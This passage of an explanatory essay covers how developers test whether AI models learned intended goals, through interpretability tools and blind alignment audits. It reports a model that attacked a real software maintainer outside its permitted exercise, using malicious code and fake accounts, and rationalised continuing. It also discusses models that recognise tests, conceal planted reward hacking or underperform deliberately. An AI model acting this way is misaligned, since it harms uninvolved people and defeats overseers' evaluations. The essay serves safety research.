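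Armstrong also explains that the new data determine which distinctions are useful. In one example, each labelled image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit. If the new images put a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between left and right. Goodman's riddle allows endless rivals to any rule, but unlabelled data narrow them to those that disagree about cases the developers actually have.

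For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues used images from the first 50 time steps of just 50 new levels as unlabelled data. The program could show a person one typical picture for each of the two candidate reward functions, so that the person could choose between them. After 100,000 more time steps of training on the chosen function, the agent turned back for coins that the original agent ignored. In one level, the original agent stayed on the left to avoid monsters near the coin, while the retrained agent went straight for the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach the agent.

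These methods date from 2022 and 2023, and researchers tested them on classifiers and a simple game, where two rules covered the main ambiguity. A language model that writes code and uses the internet can depart from its developers' intentions in many more ways. The unlabelled data would have to include situations where each of those departures changes what the model does, and the few heads a developer can train might not include one that follows the rule the model has learned.

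### Agents that ask for help

If developers have no examples of a new situation, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied ways for an agent to detect that its situation is unfamiliar and choose to ask an expert what to do, at a cost.

The decision itself is simple. If asking costs *c*, a mistake costs *L*, and the agent's own choice has a probability *p* of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when

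$$pL>c.$$

If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever *p*, the probability that acting without asking would be a mistake, is above 2%. Estimating *p* is hard because an agent that has learned a proxy goal can be confidently wrong. For example, the CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward hardly depended on the coin, so if a method relied on those estimates, the agent might run past a misplaced coin without asking.

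Developers could instead compare the agent's view with the images from training. That might reveal a coin in an unusual place, but it would also flag harmless changes such as new background colours, and asking an expert about those wastes the expert's time. The expert also has to know the answer, which is easy for a coin but not for a medical or legal question that few people have considered.

### Many goals explain the same behaviour

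Even if developers could watch a model in every possible situation, its behaviour would not determine its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, and the proof applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases.

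For any reward function and any policy, some planner connects the two. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. Three simple explanations therefore fit every agent:

$$(p_\pi,\,0),\qquad (p_g,\,R_\pi),\qquad (-p_g,\,-R_\pi).$$

In the first, the agent has no preferences and just follows its policy. In the second, it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. In the third, the reward function is reversed, so the agent dislikes everything it does and always makes the worst choice.

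These explanations look silly, but a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Each takes little more to write down than the policy itself, so they are among the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of someone's aims and biases is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account gives another that fits equally well and is almost the same length. Length depends on the language used, as it did with grue, but they expect these results to hold in any reasonable language. Unlike the grue problem, this one would remain even if we knew what the person would do in every situation.

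To get any further, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. Langosco and colleagues made one when they calculated how probable an agent's path was under a given reward function, because that calculation depends on how well agents are assumed to pursue their goals. The CoinRun agent's goal might be to go right, which it does well, or its goal might be to get the coin, and it might be bad at that particular task. We prefer the first explanation because the agent handles obstacles so well that we would expect it to get the coin if that were its goal.

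This assumption is reasonable for most release decisions, because a developer mainly needs to know what the model will do, and two explanations of the same policy predict the same actions. Their predictions can differ once the policy changes. If further training improved the agent's eyesight, an agent that wanted the coin would start collecting coins, while one that wanted to go right would move right more reliably.

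### How much a run of passed tests proves

Suppose that a developer tests a model *n* times in randomly chosen situations and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *q* and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

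because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a model in wide use might handle a million requests a day, and a 1% failure rate would then mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests.

The limit applies only to situations like those tested. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the right would pass three million tests with the coin at the right-hand end. The tests also have to be independent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 100 test scenarios three times each and saw none of the attacks they were looking for. The limit would be about 1% if all 300 runs were independent, but about 3% if the model always does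 the same thing in the same scenario, because only 100 of the runs would then count.

Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 uses, 300 random tests have about a 3% chance of including it. An adversary that searches for high regret has a much better chance. But if the search finds nothing, the developer cannot use the 3/*n* rule, because the adversary did not choose its situations at random.

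### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, were investigating an incident in July 2026 that shows how complicated this assumption has become. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had access to the real internet and tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

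Järviniemi and colleagues then built the 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would attempt this kind of attack. Each scenario named a permitted target, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they didn't try this in the other runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
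|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
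| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Two of the models never attacked, but a developer should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, and they also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. The newer models may behave better, or they may just be better at recognising tests. "Behave well" and "behave well when tested" require the same actions in any test that the model recognises,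 so such a test can't distinguish between these two goals.

A small calculation shows how much recognition could explain. Let *r* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be its attack rates with and without recognition. The measured rate is

$$a=r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0.$$

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks 60% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 58.8%. If it recognises 90%, the rate falls to 6%, even though the model is still just as likely to attack when it does not recognise a test. To bring the rate down to 1%, it would have to recognise more than 98% of tests. That seems unlikely, which is some reason to think the newer models' behaviour really did improve. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently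 attribute the fall to better alignment.

Models can also suspect that their surroundings are simulated, which might make them attack more because nobody would be hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 stated that the real maintainer was part of the exercise. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack continue.

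A model can say an action is wrong and still take it, so tests need to observe what it does. In replays of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of them, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

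To tell whether a model behaves better or has only become better at recognising tests, developers need situations that the model does not classify as tests. They can make their simulations more realistic, but models are also getting better at detecting flaws. They can also compare runs in which a model mentioned being tested with runs in which it did not, but the two sets of scenarios may differ in other ways, and the model may classify a scenario as a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A better comparison would change only whether the model classifies the situation as a test, which requires finding how the network represents that classification internally.

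## Inspecting the model's internal features before release

Sometimes the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour in every situation developers can set up, so more testing will not tell them apart. The network may still arrive at its answers differently depending on which goal it has learned. To check, developers can look for the features the network uses, change them to see which ones affect its output, and judge whether those features are relevant to the task. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which examines the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that this kind of inspection could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in deployment.

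### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen concept from those numbers. To look for gender in a model that reads biographies, they would label some biographies by gender, record the activations *x* for each one, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

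$$P(\text{woman}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

is high for women and low for men. If the probe also works on new biographies, the activations contain information about gender.

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to break the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

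$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each feature has a fixed direction *v*ᵢ, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active the feature is on input *x*. The error *ε* is what the autoencoder fails to capture, which in their case was 1–15% of the variance. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what it stands for.

To find out whether the network uses a feature, they set it to zero and measure the change in some quantity *m*, such as the classifier's loss:

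$$m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The approximation on the right lets them estimate the effects of thousands of features at once. If a feature's activation is 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 per unit of activation, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6.

If a feature is inactive on every available text, *f*ᵢ is zero and so is its measured effect, whatever effect it might have on other texts. A model that behaves well until some condition holds could therefore also pass this test, if the features that cause the bad behavior activate only under that condition.

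### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues used these tools in a method they called SHIFT. Their training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit every example either by telling professors from nurses or by telling men from women. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 features that affected its answers. After reading the texts that activated each feature, they judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession and set those to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies.

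They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Correct for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
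| After removing them and training further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The averages also tell us how the classifier did on familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Let *A* be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *B* its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

$$\text{profession}=\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad \text{gender}=\frac{A+(1-B)}{2}.$$

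For the original classifier, *A* is 99.3% and *B* is 24.5%. Removing the features lowered *A* to 92.5% and raised *B* to 84.5%. A developer who had only biographies like the training ones would have seen accuracy fall by nearly seven percentage points, and might well have restored the features.

The judgements about relevance were good. For comparison, the researchers used the balanced set's labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy on gender, and removed those instead. Accuracy on profession was the same, at 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

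SHIFT does not require anyone to name the unwanted signal in advance, but this experiment is a weak test of that advantage. The people who judged the features had designed the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. Gender is also easy to recognise in a biography, which is full of names and pronouns.

### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier. Someone first identifies a direction *v*, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction from the activations *h*:

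$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The network then has to learn the task without using the concept.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, report results for a model that learned to write insecure code and became misaligned more broadly. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Concept ablation reduced this to 2.4% when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions to ablate, and to 0.5% when they used another method.

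Both versions also reduced how much the model improved at the task, which in this artificial set-up was writing insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its success rate from 39.9% to 93.9%, while the two versions of concept ablation raised it to 84.8% and 87.3%, or 83% and 88% of that gain.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think this cost comes from removing the wrong thing. A network may need a concept for legitimate work. For example, a model that reviews code for security flaws probably needs some representation of malicious intent. They argue that developers should remove the spurious correlation and leave the concept alone. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way, finds the strongest direction *D* in the resulting change to each set of weights, and discards that model. It then trains again from the start, removing *D* from every gradient *g* that training uses to update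 the weights:

$$g'=g-\langle g,D\rangle D.$$

The formula has the same form as the previous one but leaves the activations unchanged, so the network keeps what it has already learned and cannot learn to rely more on that direction. With GRASP, none of the sampled answers were misaligned, and the model wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time.

GRASP doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted concept, but it assumes that the concept is common to all the training examples and more surprising to the original model than the task is. Something the developers want could also meet both conditions. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails to teach it a formal style, that style may be the strongest shared direction, and GRASP would block it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the direction and decide whether to remove it, the same judgement that SHIFT requires.

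Further training can also make a block less effective. When the researchers blocked a direction calculated from labelled answers instead of *D*, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two, because the model had learned other directions with the same effect.

They also fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned to the political right. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473 without GRASP and to 0.397 with it. The financial content of the model's answers scored 0.77 out of 5 without GRASP and 0.99 with it, but 1.69 before fine-tuning. A developer would therefore have done better not to use this data.

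### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for. To test whether auditors can succeed without knowing, Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues held a blind audit in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, and to conceal it when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. One technique from that work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it may have learned to conceal the objective only when it speaks as the assistant. In a later audit of this kind, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

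People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

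| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcript summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
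| Changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. Tools that do need this access helped with only some models. For models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

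Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they sometimes pointed to the answer. One model's responses were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government. With prompts from a helper model, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

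These success rates are generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would not know which one was right. They also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that changing how the training data is generated can substantially change how well interpretability tools work, even when the behaviour, its strength and the training method stay the same. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberate fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so behaviours that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

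*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use automated auditors before releasing a model. Nobody can calculate a success rate for those audits without a full list of what they should have found, and no such list exists. When Rosu and Wang tried to train better auditors, the auditors at first got worse, inventing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Such false alarms could lead a developer to train away a harmless habit. Rosu and Wang largely solved the problem by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including some models with no hidden problems. The resulting version of Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

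### Features that are present but not used

Internal tools can mislead an auditor partly because networks represent many things that do not affect a given decision. Suppose a network's activations include one number for gender and another for profession, and its answer depends only on the number for gender. A probe could still read profession from the activations perfectly.

The training data can make this worse. In the biased biographies from the SHIFT experiment, a probe for profession could predict every label correctly from gender alone, so it would be as ambiguous as the classifier it was supposed to explain. The philosopher Tim Räz adds that users choose which concepts to look for, so a successful probe may reflect their expectations more than how the network itself divides up its input.

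In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is a problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, a model decided whether to violate a safety policy. It was given ten facts about its situation, such as whether anyone was keeping logs, but its rule used at most four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

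| What the auditor saw | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and a gradient-based measure | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model works best if its answers are truthful. Otherwise, the most useful tool estimates how much each fact contributes to the decision, but it adds only about four or five percentage points.

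Zhong and colleagues then examined why the tools gave some facts higher importance scores than others. For the gradient-based measure, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation. For the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, belonging to the rule accounted for about 2% of the variation, while which fact it was accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading about, whether or not the decision depended on it. The rules were simple and the model had only two billion parameters, so the low scores are a bad sign for harder cases.

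### How readable single neurons are

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's individual units, or neurons, seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seemed to respond to a jumble turned out to respond to extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% is only a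 rough guide because it depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count.

Anthropic published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, a pairing that makes sense because the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. To read the neurons' outputs, they used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

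The disagreement with the SHIFT experiment is smaller than it looks, because the two groups used "neuron" for different things. Marks, Rager and colleagues meant any single number in a layer's activations, while the 2026 studies are about the hidden units in one kind of layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that these units give explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

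There is also good evidence that the descriptions are informative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

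Even if nearly every neuron is readable, a developer may have too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A single decision may depend on far fewer. Still, people read 67 features in SHIFT, and nobody could read 286,000 neurons without help from other models.

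Early results for safety work are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of these comparisons use only the weights, so they might expose a conditional rule before its condition is met. Measuring activations on ordinary text could not do this. All the comparisons require an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seemed only to hide it, so a developer who deletes an unwanted feature should check that it is gone.

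### From reliance to error

A description of a feature that is accurate on familiar data may not hold on new data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding when researchers check them only on the data that produced them. It recommends treating each explanation as a hypothesis that predicts when the model will fail. For instance, if a feature in the biography classifier stands for gender, removing it should change the answers for male nurses, and a developer could test this by writing a few biographies of male nurses. There is some encouraging evidence that features keep their meaning on new data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a sparse autoencoder that was trained only on text but also worked on images, though the paper cautions against reading much into this.

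Even after a developer finds out which features a model relies on, whether that reliance is a mistake depends on what the model is for. A developer who wanted the biography classifier to tell men from women could have trained the same network on the same biographies, but would keep the gender features and remove the profession features.

Inspection doesn't settle whether a correlation will hold, either. It could show how much a pneumonia detector relies on a feature that represents portable scanners, but not how hospitals will use those scanners. Switching the feature off changes only the model's diagnosis, so it cannot replace Buckner's test of intervening on the world.

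A feature that nobody can interpret is harder to deal with, because a reviewer using SHIFT has to either keep it, which may preserve a hidden shortcut, or delete it, which may discard a real regularity that people have no word for.
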